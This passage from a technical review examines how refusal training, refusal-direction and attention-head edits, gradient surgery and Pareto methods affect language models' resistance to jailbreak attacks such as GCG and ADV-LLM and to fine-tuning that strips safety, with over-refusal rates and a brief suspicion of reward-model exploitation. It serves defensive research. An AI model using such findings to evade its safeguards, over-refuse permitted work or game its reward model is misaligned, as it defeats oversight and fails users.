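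The right-hand column is less encouraging for the defender, because alignment alone predicted resistance only in Vicuna. A likely explanation is that suffixes pushed strongly aligned requests further. If two requests start with alignments of 10 and 5 and a suffix lowers both by 4, the first keeps its lead of 5. If the suffix lowers the first by 8 and the second by 3, both end at 2. The invented example of ablation and suffixes used a constant push, so it was probably too favourable to the stronger signal.

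Still, a stronger signal did not make requests significantly easier to attack in any model. Ball and colleagues also reworded the requests and found that versions with higher alignment tended to be harder to attack, but the correlations were weak (−0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama-3.2). These results compare requests to the same finished model, whereas more refusal training could strengthen the signal for every request and change other things too.

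### Strengthening the signal directly

A more direct test is to take a finished model, make its refusal signal stronger and attack it again. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) did this by writing the refusal direction into a model's weights, without further training. Models that already had safety training refused more harmful requests and resisted jailbreaks better, with little loss on standard benchmarks.

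Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, strengthened particular parts of the network instead. They used pairs of prompts that differed by a single word, such as "bomb" and "model", to find three kinds of component:

- Detection heads direct more attention to the harmful word than to its harmless replacement. (An attention head is a part of the network that moves information between tokens.)
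- Refusal heads add to the activations along a refusal direction while the model writes its answer.
- Safety neurons do the same, but each works on one token at a time and can't compare tokens.

To test whether the detection heads influence the refusal heads, Chu and colleagues ran each model on a harmful prompt but replaced its detection heads' output with what they produced on the matching harmless prompt. In five of six models, this closed 20–35% of the gap in refusal-head activity between the two prompts. In Llama-3 it closed less than 1%, so detection may affect refusal by another route in that model.

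They then doubled the output of the top 3% of detection and refusal heads and, in some models, multiplied the output of the top 1% of safety neurons by 1.5. For each model, they chose the combination that had worked best and ran new GCG searches against the edited model. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) from these searches and over-refusal on 1,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench.

| Model | ASR, original | ASR, edited | Over-refusal, original | Over-refusal, edited |
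|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 23% | 2% | 38.8% | 45.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 47% | 13% | 69.4% | 64.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 64% | 38% | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| Guanaco-7B | 90% | 82% | 19.7% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70% | 30% | 18.8% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 11% | 26.1% | 35.9% |

ASR fell in all six models, from an average of 57% to 29%. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that a stronger signal generally helps the attacker, because the attacks were adaptive and the edit involved no new training data. Part of the gain may come from greater caution, since over-refusal rose by 6 to 17 points in five of the models. In the sixth, Llama 2, over-refusal fell, but the edit made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 11.6 to 18.4.

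Strengthening more components did not always help. When choosing the combinations, Chu and colleagues also tested ADV-LLM, an attack in which a language model learns to write jailbreaks. The results for Llama-3 and Qwen3 are below.

| Components strengthened | Llama-3, plain requests | Llama-3, GCG | Llama-3, ADV-LLM | Qwen3, plain requests | Qwen3, GCG | Qwen3, ADV-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
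| None | 0% | 28% | 86% | 0% | 47% | 92% |
| Detection heads | 0% | 3% | 63% | 0% | 9% | 50% |
| Detection and refusal heads | 0% | 1% | 11% | 0% | 7% | 81% |
| Both, plus safety neurons | 9% | 3% | 73% | 0% | 0% | 71% |

In Llama-3, adding the safety neurons undid most of the gain against ADV-LLM and made the model comply with some plain requests. In Qwen3, strengthening the refusal heads as well as the detection heads slightly lowered the attack success rate under GCG but raised it from 50% to 81% under ADV-LLM.

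A critic of heavy refusal training would predict that robustness improves up to a point and then falls, and these reversals are the closest the study comes to that pattern. But even the worst edited versions did better than the originals under both attacks. Scaling the output of existing components also differs from raising the safety weight, which lets training change every part of the network. Too much scaling can push activations far outside their usual range, so general damage could explain the reversals just as well as any feature of refusal.

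### Robustness can change while the number of dimensions stays the same

If a concentrated refusal signal made models vulnerable, we might expect robustness to fall as refusal occupied fewer dimensions. Lan and colleagues tracked both during training with R2D2, the adversarial method that updates its attacks as the model changes. They calculated refusal directions at many layers and token positions, then measured the directions' effective rank, which is roughly the number of dimensions they occupy.

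The effective rank stayed near 1.24 while ASR under adaptive GCG rose from zero to 61%. A single dimension always explained at least 95% of the variation. The ordinary fine-tuning run had almost the same effective rank but a much higher ASR on the fixed attack set, so the number of dimensions doesn't explain the difference between the two runs either.

How far the directions rotated during training didn't explain the difference in robustness. By step 500, the largest rotation was 43 degrees in the R2D2 model and 53 degrees in the less robust model, which was trained with ordinary fine-tuning.

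The layer where refusal could best be controlled did change. At each checkpoint, Lan and colleagues looked for the direction that best controlled refusal without much effect on the model's predictions for safe prompts. Up to step 100, the best direction was at layer 23 or 24 of 32. By step 250 it had moved to the first layer, and its score had dropped from 1.84 to 1.13. The direction was therefore most effective when the model was hardest to attack, though the model was refusing everything at that stage.

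This doesn't contradict the study of latent adversarial training. Abbas and colleagues measured how activation differences varied across pairs of instructions, while Lan and colleagues averaged over prompts before comparing layers and positions, which hides any variation between requests. A model's refusals could therefore become more alike across requests without changing the effective rank that Lan and colleagues measured.

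Their ablation results fit less well with the idea that a low-dimensional signal is easy to switch off. At step 500, ablating the best direction cut ASR on the fixed attack set to 0.3%, the opposite of ablation's effect in the 13 chat models. At step 50, ablating a three-dimensional subspace stopped the model from refusing safe prompts, but all its answers to a set of harmless requests were then empty or nonsensical. Other directions might have worked better for an attacker, because the search excluded the last fifth of the layers and any direction that disturbed safe prompts too much.

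## Do safety and helpfulness updates work against each other?

Safety and helpfulness updates can work against each other, but removing the conflict doesn't guarantee that a model will resist attacks. Each training step moves the model's parameters in a direction that lowers the loss. Gradient conflict occurs when the direction that best improves one objective makes another worse. If refusal training conflicts with something that robustness depends on, giving the safety objective more weight could make the model less robust even as it gets better at refusing plain harmful requests.

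### How gradient surgery works

The gradient of a loss lists how quickly the loss rises as each parameter increases, so a training step goes in the opposite direction. Let g_help be the gradient of the loss on ordinary requests and g_safe the gradient of the loss on safety examples. They conflict when their dot product is negative:

g_help · g_safe < 0

Researchers often instead report the cosine, which is the dot product divided by the product of the two gradients' lengths. It runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. At 0, a small step on one objective has almost no effect on the other.

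Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, introduced a remedy called PCGrad. With two objectives, each training step works like this:

1. Compute both gradients on the current batch of examples.
2. If their dot product is zero or positive, leave them alone.
3. If it is negative, replace g_help with g_help − (g_help · g_safe / |g_safe|²) g_safe. This removes the part of g_help that points against g_safe.
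4. Do the same to g_safe, using the original g_help.
5. Add the two results and update the parameters.

A small enough step along the sum of two conflicting gradients still lowers the combined loss, so conflict alone isn't harmful. Yu, Kumar and colleagues argue that conflict does damage when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the losses curve sharply. A step then improves the dominant objective less than expected and harms the other more than expected. A heavier safety weight could cause this by making the safety gradient dominant, though they did not study refusal. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that their method, PCGrad, also has no clear goal at each step, and proposes an alternative.

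### Robustness as a third objective

Suppose a model has only two parameters. The step that best improves helpfulness is (1, 0), and the step that best improves safety is (−0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is −0.6, so they conflict. Removing the conflicting part of the helpfulness step gives

(1, 0) + 0.6 · (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, 0.48)

The new step has a dot product of zero with the safety step, so it no longer opposes safety. Adding the two steps gives a combined update of (0.04, 1.28).

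Suppose that robustness to optimized attacks improves along (0.9, −0.3). The dot product of this direction with the combined update is −0.348, so robustness falls even though the measured conflict is gone. The table compares this update with three others. Each figure is a dot product, and a positive value means the objective improves.

| Update | Helpfulness | Safety | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
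| Plain sum, (0.4, 0.8) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Helpfulness step projected, (0.04, 1.28) | 0.04 | 1.00 | −0.35 |
| Both steps projected, as in PCGrad, (0.64, 1.28) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| Safety step projected, (1, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.66 |

Only one of the four updates lowers robustness. This update projects the helpfulness step and leaves the safety step unchanged, so nearly all of the progress is in safety.

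The safety weight w can have the same effect without any projection. The weighted update (1 − w) · help + w · safety improves both helpfulness and safety when w is between 0.375 and 0.625, but robustness starts to fall once w passes about 0.54. A developer who raised w from 0.5 to 0.6 would still see both training losses improve while the model became easier to attack.

These numbers are invented, and they assume that the safety step harms robustness. If robustness improved along (0.3, 0.9) instead, all four updates in the table would raise it. A developer can't tell from the two training losses which case applies. Robustness to attack is a third objective, and lowering those losses doesn't ensure that the model stays robust.

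### How much conflict researchers have measured

In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) mixed harmful examples into a user's fine-tuning data and measured the conflict between the gradient on that data and the gradient of a safety loss.

| Share of harmful examples | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the gradients | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

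Harmless data didn't conflict with safety, and even purely harmful data gave a cosine much closer to 0 than to −1. But small cosines can be misleading, because almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with billions of dimensions. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) compared training gradients with the direction that would undo a model's alignment training. The cosines were about 0.006 across all parameters, even when the gradients and that direction were significantly related. In one part of a small model, the average cosine rose from 0.029 to 0.119 when only the 1,000 parameters that alignment had changed most were counted. The trend in Yi and colleagues' table is therefore more informative than the size of any one cosine.

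Neither of these studies compared refusal training with robustness to attack. The nearest direct measurement comes from image classifiers. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, compared the gradient on ordinary images, g_c, with the gradient on attacked versions of them, g_a. Their measure of conflict is

μ = |g_c| · |g_a| · (1 − cosine of g_c and g_a)

They proved that, when the attack's total size is at most δ, μ can grow no faster than δ². This is because μ ≤ |g_c − g_a|² / 2, and the two gradients are identical when δ is zero and differ by an amount roughly proportional to δ as it grows. In an experiment on telling apart two handwritten digits, where the researchers could calculate the worst attack exactly, μ grew almost quadratically with δ. Accuracy on both ordinary and attacked images fell as μ grew.

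This is weaker evidence of conflict than it sounds. μ can be large even if each step helps the other objective, because it is positive whenever the gradients point in different directions. It also rises with the length of the gradients, which tend to be longer when a model fits its data badly. Stronger attacks are harder to fit, so they could raise μ and lower accuracy without either change causing the other.

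Xue, Wang and colleagues then adjusted the adversarial gradient to agree better with the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, one network's accuracy rose from 82.4% to 86.6% on ordinary images and from 47.0% to 74.4% under a standard attack. When they made the attack four times as large, accuracy dropped only to 70.3%. Even a robust classifier would probably lose far more accuracy, so the method may have made the network's gradients less useful to the attacker without removing its weaknesses. Under a different attack, AutoPGD, the network's accuracy fell from 63.0% to 44.6% with the same increase in attack size.

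Researchers could make the equivalent measurement in a language model by running a new attack search against the current model and computing the gradient of the refusal loss on the resulting prompts. If this gradient's dot product with the ordinary safety gradient turned negative as training went on, further refusal training would be making the model less robust. The language-model studies discussed here didn't measure this.

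### Protecting refusals during later fine-tuning

Some AI companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and a few harmful examples in that data can undo the model's safety training. Yi and colleagues used gradient surgery to protect against this. Their method, SafeGrad, projects the gradient from the customer's data whenever it conflicts with the safety gradient, but never changes the safety gradient. This is the same one-sided projection that lowered robustness in the worked example. *NeuronGuard* (2026) describes a variant that chooses at random which of the two gradients to project, so that the same one isn't changed every time.

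SafeGrad's safety loss also differs from ordinary refusal training. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to keep the model's predictions on 100 safety prompts close to the original model's, so the model learns from the probabilities of all possible next tokens instead of a single written refusal.

In the main experiment, Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples. Most came from a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative, and 5–25% were harmful requests with harmful answers. They compared SafeGrad with ordinary fine-tuning and four defences:

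- SafeInstr mixes the safety examples into the customer's data, following Bianchi and colleagues.
- Lisa alternates between the two kinds of data and limits how far the model moves.
- BESA trains the model to be safe when it sees a secret trigger, then adds the trigger to every user's prompt.
- PTST leaves the safety system prompt out of training and restores it afterwards.

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on 1,000 plain harmful requests, as graded by a safety classifier. Each average is over five proportions of harmful data.

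| Method | ASR, 5% harmful data | ASR, 25% harmful data | ASR, average | Accuracy on the customer's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9% | 53.8% | 49.4% | 94.3% |
| SafeInstr | 3.1% | 37.5% | 22.8% | 94.2% |
| Lisa | 13.1% | 44.5% | 32.8% | 94.1% |
| BESA | 5.0% | 22.5% | 15.2% | 93.6% |
| PTST | 3.7% | 19.7% | 11.7% | 93.4% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.2% | 4.0% | 93.7% |

SafeGrad did about as well as SafeInstr and PTST when little of the data was harmful, and much better when a quarter of it was. Its average attack success rate was also low on Llama-3-8B (2.9%) and Qwen2.5-7B (5.8%).

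It is less clear how much of this came from removing conflict. With 20% harmful data, SafeInstr's ASR was 32.7%. A version of SafeGrad that used ordinary supervised refusals had 11.7%, and the full method had 4.4%. The new loss therefore accounts for the drop from 11.7% to 4.4%. The projection could account for the rest, but SafeInstr and SafeGrad also weight safety differently. SafeInstr's 100 safety examples were about 9% of its training pool, whereas SafeGrad weighted the safety and customer gradients equally (w = 0.5). A run with the same loss and weight but no projection would separate the effect of the projection from that of the weight.

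Yi and colleagues also varied the weight directly by multiplying the safety gradient by between 0.5 and 100, which raised w from 0.33 to 0.99. ASR fell from 4.4% to as low as 3.4%, and accuracy on the customer's task dropped from 93.9% to 92.8%. Almost all the safety gain came at multipliers of 10 or less. Even a very large safety weight did not make the model worse at refusing plain harmful requests, but the researchers did not test optimized attacks.

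### When harmless data breaks refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training examples are harmless and don't conflict with safety, which is evidence that conflict isn't the main cause. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed this in *When Safety Routing Breaks* by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on just 100 harmless examples from the instruction datasets Alpaca or Dolly. They also tested versions of both models that they had first trained on 256 or about 10,000 extra refusals, which brought ASR on plain requests to zero. The table gives ASR after the harmless fine-tuning.

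| Model and harmless data | No extra refusals | 256 extra refusals | 10,000 extra refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Alpaca | 75.4% | 85.7% | 59.6% |
| Llama, Dolly | 66.9% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 63.6% | 72.4% | 67.5% |
| Qwen, Dolly | 73.6% | 79.6% | 67.8% |

Before this fine-tuning, the models without extra refusals had ASRs of 6–7%. In all four rows, the version with 256 extra refusals ended up less safe than the one with none, by 4 to 10 points. The version with 10,000 was safer than the one with none in three of the four rows. So a modest amount of extra refusal training can leave a model more fragile, at least when someone later changes its parameters. This isn't evidence about optimized attacks, because Guo and colleagues tested plain requests, and an attacker who only writes prompts can't change the model's parameters.

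The fine-tuning was also fairly aggressive. Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after training on the 100 Alpaca examples. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged, Llama's ASR reached only 2.4% without extra refusals, 24.5% with 256 and 11.0% with 10,000. Qwen's stayed below 5% in every version.

They tested the role of conflict by ranking the Alpaca examples with two published methods and training Llama on the 100 that conflicted least. One method compares each example's gradient with the gradient from training on explicitly harmful data.

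| Llama version | Random examples | Least conflict, first method | Least conflict, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra refusals | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 extra refusals | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 extra refusals | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Avoiding conflict lowered ASR in five of the six comparisons. The largest drop was from 83.0% to 54.2%, and in the remaining case ASR rose from 63.4% to 70.6%. Since the least conflicting examples still broke most refusals, Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how severe the damage is but isn't necessary for it.

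That conclusion may be too strong, because conflict can appear after training has begun. Suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, both zero at the start. Refusals depend only on y, and the safety loss is λy²/2. The fine-tuning loss is −x − cxy, with c positive. At the start, the fine-tuning gradient has no y component, so there is no conflict. After training for a time t, x has grown to about t, which pushes y up to about ct²/2. The safety loss is then about λc²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies it by about 16.

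In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this result for early training. They conclude that checking for conflict only at the start gives false reassurance. In the two-parameter example, however, the dot product turns negative as soon as y moves. A method like SafeGrad, which recomputes both gradients at every step, would detect this, but choosing low-conflict examples in advance would not.

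Springer and colleagues' experiments support only part of the theory. They found that a few directions in parameter space matter far more to safety than the rest, as the theory assumes. With full fine-tuning, models that had moved further along those directions generally gave more harmful answers, but with LoRA the relationship was unclear. They did not measure the curvature that causes the drift, because it would have taken too much computing power.

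### From recognizing harm to refusing

Guo and colleagues explain the damage differently. They propose that a model learns to recognize harmful content during its original training, and that refusal training adds a route from that recognition to a refusal. The route is low-rank, meaning it depends on only a few directions in parameter space. Fine-tuning on harmless data can disrupt the route while leaving the recognition intact.

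They estimated how sensitive the model's answers are to changes in its parameters in different directions. The most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. After 100 harmless examples, sensitivity in a late part of the last layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science questions. The estimated rank, or number of directions involved, differed less, at 8 for refusals and 11 for science questions.

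They also read off which next tokens each layer favoured. In the damaged model, the signal for refusing still grew through the later layers, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. Copying the last layer's activations from the undamaged model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This result is weak evidence of where the damage began. After the last layer, the model only rescales its activations and converts them into token scores, so copying them is almost the same as copying the answer.

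How quickly refusals return is better evidence. Ten safety examples brought ASR back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 did so after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting each answer with a refusal phrase cut ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% without further training in the Llama version with 256 extra refusals. But Qi and colleagues got a similar effect in a base model with no safety training, so the drop doesn't show that the original safety training survived.

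If refusals do depend on a narrow route, an optimized prompt might also disrupt it. Guo and colleagues' experiments don't test this, because they changed the model's parameters, whereas a prompt changes only its activations.

### Removing conflict during safety training

Both SafeGrad and the routing study start with a model that already refuses and train it on something else. They show that refusals can weaken even when the new data initially has little measured conflict with safety. We can't infer from them whether weighting safety more heavily during the original refusal training makes optimized attacks easier, because there the safety updates are the new ones and the model's other abilities are at risk.

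In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply gradient surgery at this earlier stage. They compute gradients on small sets of general data, such as reasoning and coding, and remove any part of each safety update that lies along those gradients. To a first approximation, the update then leaves performance on those sets unchanged. Unlike PCGrad, the method removes this part even when it would have improved performance.

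In supervised training followed by Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method raised the average gain across ten benchmarks from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama-3.1-8B. Sun and colleagues say that conflict is only one source of the lost abilities. None of the benchmarks includes a new search for attacks, and the method protects only the abilities in its reference data, so robustness could still fall without affecting the benchmark scores.

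In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) did measure resistance to jailbreaks, using fixed sets of attacks. They trained three chat models, with and without PCGrad, on 10,000 examples from WildJailbreak, half harmful and half harmless. In the table, general ability is the average score on two knowledge tests and two mathematics tests, and ASR is measured on WildJailbreak's own jailbreak prompts. All scores are averaged over three training runs.

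| Model | Ability, original | Ability, supervised | Ability, PCGrad | ASR, original | ASR, supervised | ASR, PCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.1 | 36.8 | 59.7 | 44.4% | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.9 | 49.9 | 74.1 | 65.3% | 12.2% | 37.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.5 | 26.1 | 38.6 | 67.2% | 18.3% | 60.1% |

PCGrad recovered most or all of the lost ability in every model. It did not raise ASR on Llama, but it erased about half of the safety gain on Qwen and most of it on Mistral. The differences were smaller on two other sets of harmful prompts, and on DAN, the collection of jailbreak templates, Mistral did slightly better with PCGrad. PCGrad likely reduced the safety gain because the part of the safety update that conflicted with general ability also produced many of the refusals. The models trained without PCGrad may have refused more prompts of every kind. Cai and colleagues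 saw them decline some harmless prompts but did not measure how often.

Cai and colleagues also found that the conflict varied across attention heads. They scored each head by how strongly its safety and helpfulness gradients conflicted and how much general ability depended on it. Training only the highest-scoring quarter of Qwen's heads left general ability at 54.8, compared with 73.3 for the lowest-scoring quarter and 70.5 for a random quarter. Neither gradient conflict nor a head's importance to general ability predicted the decline in general ability well by itself.

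The score predicted safety even less reliably. Averaged over the three sets of harmful prompts, ASR on Qwen was 22.7% after training the highest-scoring heads and 18.5% after training the lowest-scoring ones. On Mistral, ASR was lower after training the highest-scoring heads (29.8%) than after training the lowest-scoring ones (34.9%).

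## Can Pareto methods find a better balance than a fixed safety weight?

Pareto methods sometimes find a better balance between the objectives a developer gives them, but carefully tuned weighted sums often perform just as well. Scalarization uses a fixed safety weight w to merge the safety and helpfulness losses into one number before training. Pareto methods keep the losses separate and look for updates that improve all of them. None of the language-model methods below optimized for resistance to adaptive attacks, so their higher harmlessness scores don't show that the models became harder to break.

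### Dominance and the Pareto front

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of achievable models that no other achievable model dominates. A developer can improve a model on one objective without making it worse on another only if the model is behind the front. In the HarmBench results, for example, Llama 2 7B Chat was safer under PAIR and R2D2 was safer under GCG, so neither dominates the other.

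Whether one model dominates another depends on which objectives are compared. Suppose model A complies with 2% of plain harmful requests and refuses 5% of harmless ones, while model B complies with 3% and refuses 10%. A dominates B because it does better on both measures. But if adaptive attacks succeed on 60% of requests against A and 30% against B, A no longer dominates once attack success is included as an objective.

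### A weight sweep with a missing objective

A simple example shows how robustness can rise and then fall as the safety weight grows. Suppose training sets a single number t, the helpfulness loss is t² and the safety loss is (t − 2)². Training minimizes

(1 − w) · t² + w · (t − 2)²

The minimum is at t = 2w. Now suppose robustness to attack has a loss of (t − 1)², which the developer left out of the sum.

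| w | t | Helpfulness loss | Safety loss | Robustness loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The safety loss falls all the way down the table, but the model gets less robust beyond w = 0.5. The drop in robustness depends on the invented robustness loss. If that loss were (t − 3)², a heavier safety weight would always improve robustness.

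A Pareto method wouldn't solve this problem by itself. Every t from 0 to 2 is on the Pareto front for the two listed losses, because any change to t makes one of them worse. Adding robustness as a third objective leaves all of these points on the front. It would show the developer the tradeoff at each value of t, but the developer would still have to choose one.

### Models that no weight selects

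Weighted sums can also miss good models. Suppose three models have helpfulness and safety losses of (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0). None dominates another. With a weight of w on safety and 1 − w on helpfulness, their weighted losses are w, 0.6 and 1 − w. The smaller of w and 1 − w is never above 0.5, so the balanced model never has the lowest weighted loss.

Minimizing the safety loss with the helpfulness loss capped at 0.6 does select the balanced model. The cap rules out (1, 0), and the balanced model has the lower safety loss of the two that remain. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) applies a similar approach to language models, treating safety as a second objective in a constrained optimization problem.

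### Using several gradients at once

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) computes a gradient g_i for each loss and chooses weights α_i that solve

minimize |α₁g₁ + … + α_m g_m|², where the α_i are non-negative and sum to 1

If the minimum is zero, the model is Pareto stationary, meaning no small step lowers every loss. Otherwise, a small step against the combined gradient lowers every loss.

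Suppose the best step for helpfulness is (1, 0) and the best step for safety is (−3, 4). Their average is (−1, 2), which improves safety but harms helpfulness. MGDA gives helpfulness a weight of 7/8 and safety a weight of 1/8, which produces (0.5, 0.5). The dot product of this step with each of the original steps is 0.5, so both objectives improve equally.

The example also shows a weakness of MGDA. The objective with the shorter gradient largely determines the step, even if that gradient is short because the objective needs little further improvement. MGDA also stops as soon as it reaches a Pareto stationary point, whatever balance the developer wanted. In the one-number example, it would stop at t = 2 if it started at t = 3, and at t = 0 if it started at t = −1. Robustness is equally poor at both points. If it started between 0 and 2, it wouldn't move at all.

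Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad) stays closer to an ordinary average. It starts with the average gradient g₀ and considers every update within a distance c · |g₀| of it, where c is between 0 and 1. It then chooses the one that gives the largest improvement to whichever objective improves least.

### RACO

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, adapted CAGrad to preference training in a method called RACO. Each training step works like this:

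1. Compute a separate Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) loss and gradient g_i for each objective.
2. Combine the gradients using the developer's weights w_i, which gives g₀ = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂.
3. Find correction weights p_i, as in CAGrad.
4. Reduce any p_i that is larger than w_i to w_i, then form G = p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ from the results.
5. Update the model against g₀ + c · |g₀| · G/|G|.

Capping the correction weights stops the correction from overriding the developer's priorities. Suppose the developer's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and CAGrad's correction weights are 0.1 and 0.9. Capping changes the correction weights to 0.1 and 0.2, so the correction favours the lower-priority objective by 2 to 1 instead of 9 to 1.

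Chen and colleagues proved that any point RACO converges to is both Pareto stationary and a stationary point of the ordinary weighted loss. The theorem therefore doesn't show that RACO can reach balances that a weighted sum can't. RACO's advantage would have to come from training faster or reaching a better stationary point when there are several. They also proved that, with two objectives, capping increases the guaranteed drop in the weighted loss at each step.

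Chen and colleagues compared RACO with DPO Loss Weight, which uses a fixed weighted sum of the DPO losses, and AMoPO, which adjusts its weights during training. The first task was to write good, short summaries of Reddit posts, using 92,858 pairs of summaries. In 60% of the pairs, people preferred the longer summary, so the two objectives conflicted. They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B chat models with five weights between 0.2 and 0.8, and RACO had the best Pareto front on both models. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, it was the only method that also increased Llama's preference for shorter summaries.

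The safety experiments used helpfulness and harmlessness labels from BeaverTails with chat and base versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. Two judge models scored the answers, and RACO generally had a better Pareto front than the baselines. With a heavy weight on harmlessness, however, RACO scored slightly lower than the baselines on harmlessness and much higher on helpfulness.

GPT-5.1 also compared the answers in pairs, with instructions to put harmlessness first. The table gives RACO's win rates against the two baselines on three of the models.

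| Weight on harmlessness | Qwen3 chat | Qwen3 base | Gemma-3 chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 64% and 79% | 58% and 43% | 48% and 46% |
| 0.5 | 51% and 59% | 64% and 49% | 49% and 47% |
| 0.2 | 53% and 66% | 54% and 54% | 55% and 64% |

On the fourth model, the base version of Gemma, RACO won between 59% and 77% of comparisons at the two lower weights. The exact percentages all fit a test set of 83 prompts, which would give each a margin of error of about 11 points. Many of the results therefore can't be distinguished from a draw. Chen and colleagues also used different values of c for different models, from 0.4 to 0.8. The baselines have no such setting, so the extra tuning could explain part of RACO's advantage.

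### GAPO and PAMA

*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes MGDA so that short gradients no longer dominate. The method, GAPO, divides each gradient by its length (or the square of its length) before solving for the weights. Objectives with longer gradients, which probably have more room to improve, then improve faster.

The experiments used reinforcement learning on PKU-SafeRLHF to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, with one reward model scoring helpfulness and another scoring harmlessness. The baselines included Safe RLHF, which maximizes helpfulness subject to a limit on harm, and Fast RL, which changes the reward weights during training. The GAPO row is for the version that divides by length.

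| Training | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 | 79.8% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |

GAPO dominated the other three methods that combined both objectives. The model trained only on harmlessness had the best harmlessness score because it refused most prompts. Safe RLHF barely improved harmlessness. Li and colleagues suspect this is because the starting model already nearly met the limit on harm. Once a model meets a constraint, training does little to make it safer.

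The two reward models used in training also produced the scores in the table, so some of the gain may come from exploiting those models' errors. Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare the models' answers to 83 red-team prompts, and GAPO still did well. But they didn't search for new prompts to attack each model.

A version called P-GAPO lets the developer set priorities. It scales every gradient to the same length and then adds them with fixed weights, so it is also a kind of weighted sum. It usually did better than an ordinary weighted sum of rewards when helpfulness had a weight of 0.4 or 0.6, but slightly worse at 0.8 and at 0.2, where safety had the most weight.

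*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) introduces PAMA, a method of this kind designed to need less computation. PAMA replaces each gradient in MGDA's optimization problem with an advantage, a number that measures how much better an answer scored than expected. For 10 objectives and 10 billion parameters, the paper estimates that choosing the weights takes about 10 operations instead of 10¹². Updating the model takes about as much computation as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

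PAMA sets negative advantages to zero, so the solution for a single answer is its smallest advantage. An answer that does worse than expected on any objective therefore contributes nothing to the update.

He and Maghsudi trained GPT-2 to write long, positive film reviews, GPT-2 XL to write long, funny answers, and Llama 2 7B to write long, harmless ones. PAMA reached higher rewards than a fixed weighted sum and a less computationally demanding version of MGDA in nearly every case, although the weighted sum also did well on length with GPT-2 XL. Length is a poor measure of helpfulness, so even the Llama experiment provides little evidence about the balance between safety and usefulness.

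*Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that weighted sums and MGDA both converge too early on a poor compromise. Its method lets one objective get worse for a while if the others gain enough. On Llama-3.1-8B, a judge model scored its responses 9.28 for harmlessness and 5.71 for helpfulness, compared with 8.87 and 5.18 for GAPO. A developer using this method for safety training would have to accept that harmlessness might fall temporarily.

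### When the preference data conflict

The training data limit how good any of these balances can be. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 53.8% of BeaverTails answer pairs, one answer is more helpful and the other more harmless. In HelpSteer, a dataset about general answer quality, the objectives conflicted in 12–18% of cases, depending on the number of objectives counted.

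Suppose that answer A is more harmless and answer B is more helpful. Let z be β times how much training has raised the log probability of A relative to B. The weighted DPO loss for this pair is

−w · log σ(z) − (1 − w) · log σ(−z)

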